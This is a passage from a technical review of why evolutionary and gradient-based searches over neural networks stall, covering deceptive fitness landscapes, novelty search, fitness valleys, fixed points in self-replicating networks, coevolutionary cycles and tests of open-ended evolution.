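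Automatic searches with a finished Picbreeder image as their target supported this suspicion, because they still produced poor results after 30,000 generations. Most ancestors of the site's best-known picture, a skull, did not look like skulls. A more accurate measure of resemblance would not have helped, because the search would have rejected those ancestors even more reliably.

Lehman and Stanley's answer was novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores the goal. It keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. A candidate x receives the score:

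ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. In the maze experiments, a behaviour was a simulated robot's final position, and dist was the squared distance between two final positions. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops 10 units from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 100, even if it is further from the goal.

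The robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. The ordinary fitness function rewarded it for ending close to the goal, so dead-end passages that pointed towards the goal scored well. In the harder of two mazes, the robot had to pass through areas with much lower fitness. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings and three kinds of reward, 40 times each:

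| Reward | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations to solve the medium maze, while fitness search took 56,334. In the hard maze, fitness search did no better than choosing parents at random. All these runs used NEAT, which protects diversity by dividing the population into species, so lost diversity is a poor explanation for the failures.

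The same problem occurred in later experiments with harder mazes. In the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), searching for the objective failed in all 100 runs.

Novelty search also did better than fitness search on a task without a maze, getting two-legged robots to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness search walked 6.8. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that lunges forward and falls covers some ground immediately, while one making an early attempt at a rhythmic gait may fall sooner. The networks from novelty search also had about a third as many connections, which suggests that fitness search can add to bloat when it makes little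 progress.

Deception is easier to recognise if the logs record what candidates do as well as their scores. When Lehman and Stanley plotted the final positions of robots in a maze, those from fitness search clustered in the dead ends, while those from novelty search were spread throughout the maze. Another sign of deception is that runs with different random seeds all stall at the same behaviour.

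### Novelty in large spaces

One objection to novelty search is that there are far too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could score well on novelty by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness search succeeded in 2, so it was not a useful alternative.

They reply that a large space of behaviours need not be a problem. With the walls back in place, they described each behaviour by 200 positions along the robot's route, or 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They argue that NEAT helps because it starts with small networks, which tend to produce simple behaviours first. Many settings of the weights also lead to the same behaviour. Such and colleagues worked with much larger networks, and their genetic algorithm got stuck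 in a maze when it selected for progress but solved it when it selected for novelty.

These results address the concern about the number of weights, and partly the one about the length of the description, but not the original objection, because the walls still limited where a robot could go. A language model can write endless different strings of nonsense, and nothing like a wall would force a novelty search towards useful answers. Lehman and Stanley suggest adding a minimal criterion, a requirement that every candidate must meet before its novelty counts. For a language model, the criterion might be a grammatical answer in the right format.

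The success of novelty search also depends on how behaviour is measured. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by the fitness score, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, even if one is in a dead end and another is on the right route. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares worked much better, although it took about three times as many evaluations as using exact positions.

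Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with ordinary fitness. The best known, MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the space of behaviours into cells and works as follows:

1. It picks a network from a random occupied cell, copies it and mutates the copy.
2. It runs the copy, records its behaviour and fitness, and finds the matching cell.
3. If the cell is empty, or its network has a lower fitness, the copy takes the place.

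A robot near the start of the maze does not compete with one in a dead end, so both stay available as parents. The solution in each cell also improves over time, whereas pure novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. The method needs a measure of behaviour with few enough cells to fill. Dividing each measurement into ten ranges gives 100 cells for two measurements and ten billion for ten.

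### A valley that selection will not cross

Sometimes the score is a good guide almost everywhere, but the population has to go through one or two harmful changes to reach a better solution. Each change lowers fitness on its own, so strict selection removes it before the next one can occur. Such a valley differs from deception in degree, because a very wide valley in effect makes the score deceptive.

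Lenski, Ofria and colleagues followed populations across such valleys in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete for processor time. A program earned extra time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, returns a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit. Performing it multiplied a program's energy supply by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it.

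Each population started as 3,600 identical copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. It evolved in none of another 50 that were rewarded only for EQU, although these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). The search needed some intermediate rewards, but no particular simple function was necessary. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two simple functions at a time.

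Lenski and colleagues then traced one successful population back to its ancestor. EQU had appeared after 111 steps, each with one or more mutations. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half.

One of the two came immediately before EQU and halved the program's energy reward by destroying its ability to perform NAND, a simple function. Only two programs ever had this version of the code. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplied the reward by 32, but destroyed another function, AND, which had multiplied it by 4. Over the two steps, the reward changed by a factor of ½ × 32 ÷ 4 = 4.

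The harmful mutation might have been present only by coincidence when the next mutation produced EQU. To check, the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer do so. They repeated the test in the other populations. The mutation just before EQU had been harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those EQU depended on it. They tested only the last step before EQU, so earlier harmful mutations may have mattered too.

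Most populations therefore found EQU without a harmful mutation immediately beforehand, and rewarding simpler functions made a much larger difference than crossing fitness valleys. Avida also makes such crossings unusually easy, because a program with half the usual fitness reproduces more slowly but can still leave offspring before a neighbour overwrites it. A genetic algorithm that keeps only the top 20 of 1,000 candidates would almost certainly have discarded that program.

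In the logs, a fitness valley looks like a long period of flat scores, sometimes followed by a sudden jump. The ancestry of a successful run is better evidence. If a parent of the improved network scored lower than its own parent, the researcher can undo the mutation that lowered the score in the improved network, as Lenski and colleagues did, and check whether the improvement remains.

The first remedy is to reward useful intermediate steps, if they are known. The second is to let worse candidates survive for a while, by keeping more parents or separating the population into species. Simulated annealing, which improves one solution at a time, does this by accepting a drop in fitness of Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, it accepts a drop of 1 about 37% of the time and a drop of 5 less than 1% of the time.

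Larger mutations can also cross the valley. If one weight has to change by at least 1, a random change with σ = 0.2 is large enough about once in 3.5 million attempts, and one with σ = 0.5 about once in 44. In a large network, a larger σ also disturbs all the other weights, so applying the larger changes to one layer at a time may work better.

### Telling the causes apart

Four experiments help separate the causes. We expect the outcomes below based on the mechanisms, but a real run can have more than one problem.

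| Test | Lost diversity | Deceptive score | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with new seeds | Runs stop at different solutions, some of them better | Most runs stop at the same behaviour | A few runs get across, at very different times |
| Add networks from other runs | Progress resumes | The newcomers' descendants end up in the same dead end | Helps only if a newcomer is already across |
| Continue with a larger σ | Variety and progress return | Little lasting gain | An occasional sudden jump |
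| Change the score to reward novelty | Some improvement | Large improvement | Some improvement, if worse candidates survive |

Restarts should come first because they need no new code, but ten are not always enough. If a search succeeds in 3 of 40 runs, as fitness search did in the hard maze, ten restarts will all fail about 46% of the time. At Avida's success rate of 23 in 50, all ten would fail only about 0.2% of the time.

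Another check for deception is to rerun the search with random scores. If selecting on the real score does no better, more computation is unlikely to help until the score changes. Each variant should get as many evaluations as the original, and the results should be compared on the real score. A new score also needs a new check for loopholes.

### Are true peaks rare in large networks?

At a local peak, fitness curves downwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a level point in a landscape with d dimensions would be a peak with probability 1/2ᵈ. This is one in four for two weights and about one in 10⁸⁴⁴ for the walker with 2,804 weights. Nearly all level points in the walker's landscape would then be saddles, where fitness rises in at least one direction.

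The assumption is too simple, because a search climbs rather than visiting level points at random, and higher level points are more likely to curve downwards in most directions. Real networks also have many flat directions. The calculation is therefore a reason to expect few isolated peaks, but it cannot be used to estimate their number. The lack of a barrier between Hoy and colleagues' evolved and GRPO-trained networks fits this expectation but does not confirm it.

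In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) write that gradient training gets trapped in local minima of the error before it finds the well-organised networks known from Picbreeder. They infer this from the training results and do not measure the curvature where training stopped. Another possible explanation is that the network already draws almost the right picture, so little error remains to drive reorganisation.

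A saddle can still stop an evolutionary search in practice. If fitness rises in only one of d directions, typically only about 1/√d of a random change's length lies in that direction, and curvature in the other directions easily hides the gain. Reducing σ and scoring on a larger batch can make the slope detectable. When the score is differentiable, a single backward pass shows whether the gradient is zero.

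Adding weights cannot remove deception, however, because the maze score depends only on where the robot stops. If that position shifts gradually as the weights change, every route from the dead end to the goal passes through positions with lower scores, however many weights the network has. The search can avoid those positions only if a small change in the weights makes the robot's final position jump.

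### Inside networks bred without a target

The route a search takes may also affect how easily it can continue. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared Picbreeder's skull network with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Both networks calculate a pixel's colour from its position, so each hidden unit's response can be drawn as a picture.

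The two networks' outputs looked the same, but their hidden units differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink, while similar changes in the gradient-trained network distorted the whole picture.

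Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because unrelated features affect one another. They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. Picbreeder's users found symmetrical shapes long before they found a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry.

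Fractured networks could be more prone to dead ends. If one weight controls both sides of a face, a single mutation can widen both. If each side has its own weights, a mutation that widens one side makes the face lopsided, and selection may reject it before a second mutation widens the other. This prediction is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues did not test whether further evolution stalls more often from fractured networks.

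Kumar and colleagues compare three small picture networks in detail, and people who liked symmetry chose the pictures. The comparison also varies more than the use of gradients, because Picbreeder had no fixed target, used human judgement and grew its networks gradually. In earlier work they cite, NEAT also produced much larger networks than the originals when given a Picbreeder image as its target, so gradients are probably not the whole explanation.

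Do and colleagues argue that depth and wiring matter too. They kept the skull network's sparse wiring, replaced most of its other weights with random ones and trained it with gradients. Many of its hidden units became symmetrical, though the result was less orderly than the original. They also pruned a dense network from 5,477 weights to 343 by removing units that responded alike, and again found more regular features. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect.

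Their numerical measure is less convincing. They change each weight slightly and use a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images, to check whether the picture still shows the same object. A weight that has no effect on the picture passes this test as easily as one that controls a meaningful feature.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley from the original study, present a stronger challenge in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026). They kept gradient training and a fixed target, but added a second network trained to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first when that activity was hard to compress. Networks trained this way to draw Picbreeder images had visibly more regular hidden units.

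The method also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. The transformer reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems after a median of 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the second network. Some other versions of the method often failed, and the experiments used only small networks. Even so, the results are good evidence that regular internal structure does not require a search without a target.

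Dropping the target isn't enough to keep a search moving either. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of people choosing the parents. The pictures differed clearly from those that people had bred. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, that the models often noticed interesting patterns but were more likely than people to get stuck in them.

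## Recognising a fixed point

A search that has stopped improving may have reached a fixed point, a set of weights W that its update rule F maps to itself, so that F(W) = W. A fixed point is stable if nearby weights move back towards it, and unstable if they move away.

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. It is a dead end only if a better solution exists elsewhere. For example, a hill-climber, which changes the weights at random and keeps only improvements, stops at the best solution and at poor local peaks, but only the poor peaks are dead ends. A fixed point can also be trivial. A network that has to output its own weights does so perfectly if they are all zero, but it can do nothing else.

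The basic test is to move the weights slightly, continue the search and see whether they return. This test also detects searches that have stopped for lack of information. If all candidates in an evolution strategy tie wherever the central network is placed, the update is always zero. Every state is then a fixed point, but none is stable, because a network moved to a new position stays there.

### A network with one weight

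The simplest network that can process itself has a single weight w and returns wx for an input x. If its input is its own weight, it returns w². Replacing the weight with this output gives the rule w ← w², which has two fixed points, 0 and 1.

| Start | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
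| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 4.59 | 21.11 |

The derivative of w² is 2w. At w = 1 it equals 2, so a small error roughly doubles at each step. At w = 0 it is zero, and small errors vanish. In general, a fixed point of a one-weight rule is stable if the derivative there lies between −1 and 1, so here only the trivial solution, w = 0, is stable. Starting weights between −1 and 1 converge to zero, and those below −1 or above 1 grow to infinity.

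A network can therefore copy itself accurately once and still be unstable. A weight of 1.001 produces an output within about 0.001 of itself, but after ten steps the weight has grown to 2.78.

Gradient training can make the other fixed point stable. Suppose the training program uses the current weight as both the input x and the correct answer, and holds both constant while it calculates the slope of the error (wx − x)². With a learning rate η, the update is:

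w ← w − 2ηw²(w − 1)

The fixed points are still 0 and 1, but with η = 0.1, a weight of 0.9 now rises to 0.916 and one of 1.1 falls to 1.076. Near 1, each step removes about 20% of the error. Small positive weights move away from zero, although small negative ones still move slowly towards it.

### How self-replicating networks end up

The same contrast appears in networks with more weights. *Self-Replication in Neural Networks* (Gabor, Illium and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways for a network to process its own weights. A weightwise network receives one weight at a time, along with numbers giving the weight's position, and returns a new value for that weight. An aggregating network processes averages of groups of weights, and a recurrent network reads the weights in sequence.

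The two experiments used 50 small linear networks of each type, starting from random weights. In one, each network's output repeatedly replaced its weights, as in w ← w². In the other, backpropagation trained each network to return its current weights. A network counted as a replicator if it reproduced every weight to within 0.0001.

| Type | Self-application: all zero | Self-application: diverged | Training: non-trivial replicator | Training: diverged | Training: none of these |
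|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weightwise | 27 | 23 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregating | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Recurrent | 4 | 46 | 0 | 38 | 12 |

Self-application never produced a non-trivial replicator in 150 attempts. Gabor and colleagues argue that backpropagation lets such replicators arise naturally. It produced them every time in weightwise networks but never in the other two types, so the design of the network matters as much as the training method.

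The weightwise task is unusually easy because the network receives as input the weight it has to return, and only needs to pass it through unchanged. A network with 14 weights in three layers can do this with three weights along one path set to 1 and the rest set to 0.

Even this perfect copier is unstable under self-application. Suppose the network multiplies each weight it receives by a number a, slightly different from 1, and ignores the position. One self-application multiplies all the weights by a, including the three along the path, so the multiplier becomes a³ × a = a⁴. A small error therefore roughly quadruples at each step. If a is 1.0001, five steps raise the multiplier to about 1.11.

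In *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022) allow for rounding by calling a network an ε-fixpoint if self-application changes every weight by less than ε. They report that training usually reaches non-trivial replicators with ε no larger than 10⁻⁷. To test stability, they added noise and counted how many self-applications a network survived before its copying error exceeded 10⁻⁵. Networks trained as parts of a larger network lasted longer on average than replicators trained alone and even than perfectly constructed ones, but the results varied widely.

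A quine is a program that prints its own code. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes a network that outputs its own weights. This is harder than copying an input, because the network receives only a weight's position and must store the weight's value in some form. The network had 20,100 adjustable weights, and its error was the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted weights.

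| Training | Total error | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| Gradient training, 100 passes | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| Gradient training alternating with self-application, 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

Self-application alone quickly reduced all the weights to zero. Alternating it with gradient training gave by far the lowest error and kept the weights at a normal size. Checking the weights' size is essential because if every weight and prediction shrinks tenfold, the squared error falls a hundredfold, even though the copy is no more accurate relative to the weights. Chang and Lipson showed that their best network is a good approximate replicator, but they did not test whether it is stable, meaning that it would stay near its solution under continued self-application without training.

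Chang and Lipson also tried hill-climbing, which they describe as an evolutionary algorithm with a population of one. It took about 5,000 passes to match what plain gradient descent achieved in ten. Hill-climbing greatly improved the solution from plain gradient descent, but not the one from Adamax, the better gradient method. They take this as a sign that the Adamax solution was a local optimum. That is plausible, but random changes to 20,100 weights could also miss a small improvement.

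### Giving the replicator a second task

A second task rules out the all-zero solution, because a network of zeros cannot perform it. Chang and Lipson trained a version of their quine to recognise handwritten digits as well. It reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for an identical network trained only on digits. After the first few passes, however, further training improved its digit recognition but increased its replication error.

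*Self-Replication Goals*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Gabor, Illium, Zorn and Linnhoff-Popien, reports that an additional task can stabilise self-replication, a more encouraging result than Chang and Lipson's. The results probably differ because of how much the two tasks compete. Gabor and colleagues' earlier weightwise networks only had to pass a number through, while Chang and Lipson's network had to use the same units to store thousands of weights and recognise images.

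Illium and colleagues studied a larger structure in which a small self-replicating network takes the place of each weight. When the structure learned to add two numbers, all the small networks became replicators. When it learned to classify digits, some specialised in replication and others in classification. Removing the ones that only replicated barely changed the structure's accuracy, so a network can pass every test for a fixed point and still contribute little to the task.

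In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) objects that neural network quines do not really replicate themselves, because an outside program trains and copies them. A network trained only to reproduce its weights also cannot evolve on its own, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. Schmidgall instead trained a network to generate the code of the program that trains it. Each program then produced two offspring with mutated settings, such as the learning rate and the number of hidden units, and at most 16 programs could run at once.

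Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. The learning rate rose from 0.001 and settled around 0.015 in the faster replicators. The population had thus settled on one setting, although its members still varied. The basic training procedure stayed the same throughout because mutation could not change it.

### Fixation of one variant

Fixation occurs when every member of a population carries the same variant. If all the candidates are identical, copying, selection and crossover can only reproduce them, so the population is a fixed point of these operations. Mutation can still change the population, so it is not a fixed point of the full search.

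A variant can become fixed without being better. In a population of N equally fit candidates, chance alone eventually leaves the whole population descended from one of them, and each has a 1/N probability of being that ancestor. The genetic algorithm in Such et al. kept 20 parents per generation. If all scores had tied and the algorithm had not preserved an elite, those parents would typically have descended from a single ancestor about 38 generations earlier.

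The seed lists in which Such and colleagues stored their networks provide an easy test, because networks with a common ancestor share the beginning of their lists. If every list begins with the same 50 seeds, the whole population descends from one network in generation 50.

To find out whether selection maintains the winner, a researcher can switch off mutation, replace 10% of the population with an older variant and repeat the run many times. If the older variant is neutral, it should take over in about 10% of runs. If it takes over far less often, selection favours the current winner. A single run is not enough to tell, because a neutral variant disappears about 90% of the time.

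Competition between good variants can delay fixation. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes networks that classify images and copy their own genetic description, with mutations arising from copying errors. In a population of 1,000 networks followed for 6,000 generations, beneficial lineages arose at the same time and hindered each other's spread, which is called clonal interference. The mutations changed the networks' structure and training settings, so this is only indirect evidence about searches over weights.

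### An evolution strategy near its optimum

An evolution strategy with constant settings does not come to rest at the top of a peak, because its random changes never get smaller. Liang and colleagues model this with a landscape that curves downwards from its highest point. Let x be the network's distance from the best value in one direction, λ the curvature in that direction and ε a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. For an update with unnormalised scores, their model is:

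x ← (1 − αλ)x + (ασ/√N)ε

The first term pulls the network towards the optimum, which is a stable fixed point of the average movement. The second keeps pushing the network away. Eventually the two balance, and x has the same variance V before and after an update:

V = (1 − αλ)²V + α²σ²/N

Solving for V gives ασ²/(Nλ(2 − αλ)). The average loss of fitness in this direction is ½λV, which is about ασ²/(4N) when αλ is small. This doesn't depend on the curvature λ, so strongly and weakly curved directions contribute about equally to the final loss. The network drifts further in a weakly curved direction, but fitness falls less over a given distance.

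Liang and colleagues simulated 16 strongly curved directions and 112 weakly curved ones. By this approximation, the weakly curved directions account for seven-eighths of the final loss but take about 20 times as long to reach their balance. Fitness therefore rises quickly, peaks, and then declines to a plateau. Increasing the population size N raises the plateau, and quadrupling it should cut the remaining loss to a quarter.

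The late fall in reward in a real language model fits this account and appeared with populations of 10, 20 and 30. GRPO showed a similar but noisier pattern, so the pattern is not specific to evolutionary search. The exact height of the plateau is still only a theoretical prediction for real language models.

Comparing the outputs of central networks saved at different times can reveal a fixed point. Suppose the networks from generations 400, 450, 500 and 600 answer the same questions. If the network is hovering around a fixed point, the answers at generation 600 should differ from those at generation 400 about as much as the answers at 450 or 500 do. If the differences keep growing, the behaviour is still changing. Distances between weights are less useful, because weights that don't affect the outputs keep drifting after the behaviour has settled.

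Comparing each network with the one two generations earlier also helps to detect two-step cycles. The two-weight network that jumped between 2.9 and 3.4 changed in every generation but returned to the same place every second generation. Gabor and colleagues checked for such cycles in their self-replicating networks and found none.

The next step is to halve α and continue from a saved network. In the model, this roughly halves the remaining loss but doubles the time the network needs to settle. If the score rises to a higher plateau, noise was limiting the search. If it doesn't, the network may already be at the peak, or the search may have hit one of the obstacles that cause dead ends.

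### Populations that chase each other

In coevolution, candidates are scored against opponents that are evolving too, as when two populations of networks learn a game by playing each other. A fixed point may exist that neither side ever reaches. Suppose one player has a weight u and scores uv, while the other has a weight v and scores −uv. If both move along their own slopes at the same time, the updates are:

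u ← u + ηv and v ← v − ηu

The only fixed point is u = v = 0. Both players respond correctly to their current opponent in every round, but each round multiplies u² + v² by 1 + η², so they spiral away from the fixed point. With η = 0.1, they go around it once in about 63 rounds, and after 100 rounds they are 64% further from it than at the start.

Rock, paper, scissors produces a simpler cycle. If each new champion is the best reply to the last, paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock returns. Each champion beats its predecessor, so the scores appear to show endless progress. Cycling also occurs in weight search. When Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved the weights of networks controlling predator and prey robots in the 1990s, they saw populations return to earlier strategies.

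Coevolution can also stall because one side becomes too strong, a problem researchers call disengagement. If every predator catches every prey in the same time, all the predators get the same score, and so do all the prey. Selection then has no differences to act on, and both populations drift. The remedy is to restore differences in the scores, for example by giving the prey a head start or bringing back weaker predators.

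In a mediocre truce, both sides play badly, but neither can improve its result through small changes. For example, suppose all the networks always play for a draw, which is worth half a point. A mutant that attacks clumsily, winning 30% of its games and losing the rest, averages 0.3 points and disappears. A skilled attacker that won 60% would spread, but selection removes the clumsy attackers from which it might have evolved.

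Playing the latest champion against saved opponents separates some of these cases:

| | Previous champion | Two champions back | Three champions back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Win | Win | Win |
| Rock-paper-scissors cycle | Win | Loss | Draw |
| Truce | Draw | Draw | Draw |

Detecting longer cycles requires a longer record, and real games must be repeated many times. This test can't detect disengagement, because the dominant side beats old opponents as easily as new ones, but the spread of scores within each generation can reveal it. A run of draws is also ambiguous, because both sides may be playing perfectly or may have evolved to settle for draws. Opponents from separate runs can help distinguish the two, because they did not evolve alongside the champions. If one of them regularly beats the champions, the champions can still improve.

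Truces and disengagement follow from how these games are scored, but the examples here are theoretical and do not show how common either is in searches over network weights. Competition between programs has led to both stalemate and continued change. Schmidgall recounts that in 1961 programmers at Bell Labs created Darwin, a game in which programs tried to stop each other from running. It ended within weeks, when Robert Morris wrote a program that no rival could beat. In Tierra, a later system of self-copying programs, parasites evolved to use other programs' copying code, and hyper-parasites then evolved to exploit the parasites.

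## Testing whether a search is open-ended

An open-ended search keeps producing new and useful things without a foreseeable stop. A search can avoid dead ends and fixed points without being open-ended, because it may spend thousands of generations refining one solution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. The two main approaches are to count innovations that last and to measure whether an observer can keep learning from what the search produces.

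### Why a rising score is not enough

A network that starts at 20% accuracy can gain at most 80 points in total, so its gains must eventually shrink. Accuracy could still rise in every generation, for example if each one halved the remaining gap to 100%, but after ten generations less than 0.1 points would remain.

The same slowdown may not show up in a score that has no ceiling. The log-odds of an accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. In the example above, accuracy levels off while the log-odds soon rises by about 0.7 per generation. Both scores rank networks in the same order, so whether a score has a ceiling can depend only on the scale used.

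A flat score can also hide something new, such as an ability that the fitness function does not measure.

### 60,000 generations of bacteria

One of the longest fitness records comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze living samples so they can later thaw the old bacteria, grow them together with new ones, and compare their growth rates. The ratio of the two rates is the relative fitness, w.

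Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, with t as the number of generations:

- With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The first curve cannot exceed 1.7007, while the second has no upper limit. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the predictions with more than 1,100 new competitions. It used nine of the populations because the standard measurement no longer worked for the other three.

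| Generations | Observed gain | Power law | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Whole period | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The curve with a ceiling predicted far too little improvement. The power law came much closer, although the bacteria improved slightly more than it predicted. The power law had also predicted later fitness accurately from the first 20,000 generations alone. These results are strong evidence against a ceiling near 1.70, but a curve with a much higher ceiling could look like a power law for 60,000 generations.

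With such a small exponent, a power law also slows severely. By generation 60,000, the fitted curve rises about 180 times more slowly than at the start. Doubling the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%, because 2^0.095 is about 1.07. Doubling fitness takes 2^(1/0.095), or roughly 1,500, times as many generations. From generation 60,000, that would take about 89 million generations, or some 37,000 years at the experiment's pace.

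Fitness gains also varied between populations. The population with the lowest fitness gained only 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the others gained 3.7% to 7.6%. Lenski and colleagues suggest that this population had moved into a region of the fitness landscape with less room for improvement.

One population evolved the most striking innovation, the ability to grow on citrate. Citrate had always been in the medium, but none of the other populations could use it. The researchers had to exclude this population from these results because its new ability made the standard fitness measurement unsuitable. For the other nine populations, the fitness curve alone cannot show whether the gains came from new abilities or from refining old ones.

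### Counting innovations that last

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, count components instead of measuring fitness. A component can be a genotype, a gene or a biological family, and each has a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists. This count is its activity, aᵢ(t), which drops to zero if the component goes extinct. Three statistics summarise the counts:

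- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is (1/D) Σ aᵢ(t).
- New activity is the same sum divided by D, but includes only components whose activity lies between two thresholds, a₀ and a₁.

If three components are 2, 5 and 11 steps old and the thresholds are 4 and 6, diversity is 3, mean activity is 6 and new activity is 5/3.

The thresholds pick out components that have lasted only just long enough to suggest that selection favours them. To set the thresholds, the researchers run a second population, called a neutral shadow. It has the same mutation rate as the real run and the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but the individuals that reproduce and die are chosen at random, so components survive only by luck. The thresholds lie just below and just above the age at which a component is equally likely to come from either population. Subtracting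 the shadow's activity from the real run's leaves the part due to selection.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Some runs of Echo |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate while competing for resources. It did not reach class 3 at any setting Bedau and colleagues tried. They placed the fossil record in class 3 using two databases, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. That result is less secure, because they could not run a shadow of life on Earth and treated a family's presence in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier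 to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

A statistic f(t) counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by t, does not approach zero as t grows, so it must grow at least linearly. If diversity grew like √t, it would eventually pass any number but still count as bounded, because √t/t goes to zero. A search whose diversity or activity growth slowed as much as the bacteria's fitness gains would therefore fail the test, even if that growth never stopped.

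The test may also be too easy to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a toy model in which 32-bit strings, called parasites, spread over a grid of 65,536 hosts. A parasite's fitness was the number of its bits that matched its host's fixed string. Diversity grew until the program stopped with half the grid full. Maley classed the model as unbounded but conceded that nobody would accept it as open-ended.

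Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* rejects that classification because the model had less new activity than its shadow and ran only while it was filling empty space. The objection is sound, since Maley had to assume that the model would later overtake its shadow. But Maley's broader point holds, because diversity can grow for a long time without producing anything surprising.

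Channon's own system, Geb, has no fitness function. Up to 400 agents live on a grid, and evolved neural networks control when they move, reproduce and kill each other. The components are parts of the genetic rules that build these networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, diversity stayed bounded but mean activity kept growing. Channon also counts this combination as class 3, because total activity still grows without limit.

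Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. Over a long run, the shadow population drifts so far from the real one that comparing them means little, and a single component that never dies can keep raising mean activity forever. He reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps and also measured median activity. Of 20 runs, 15 still passed, three effectively died out and two stagnated.

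This is the best evidence here that an artificial system can keep accumulating useful components, but what the later components did is unclear. Channon could describe the first few strategies, such as turning in circles while attacking and reproducing, but found later ones too difficult to analyse. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls the activity test the best available, but notes that it does not measure whether new components build on earlier ones. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), a review, concludes that no virtual world had yet shown a lasting drive towards greater diversity and complexity. Geb does not meet that standard because its diversity is bounded.

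### Whether an observer can keep learning

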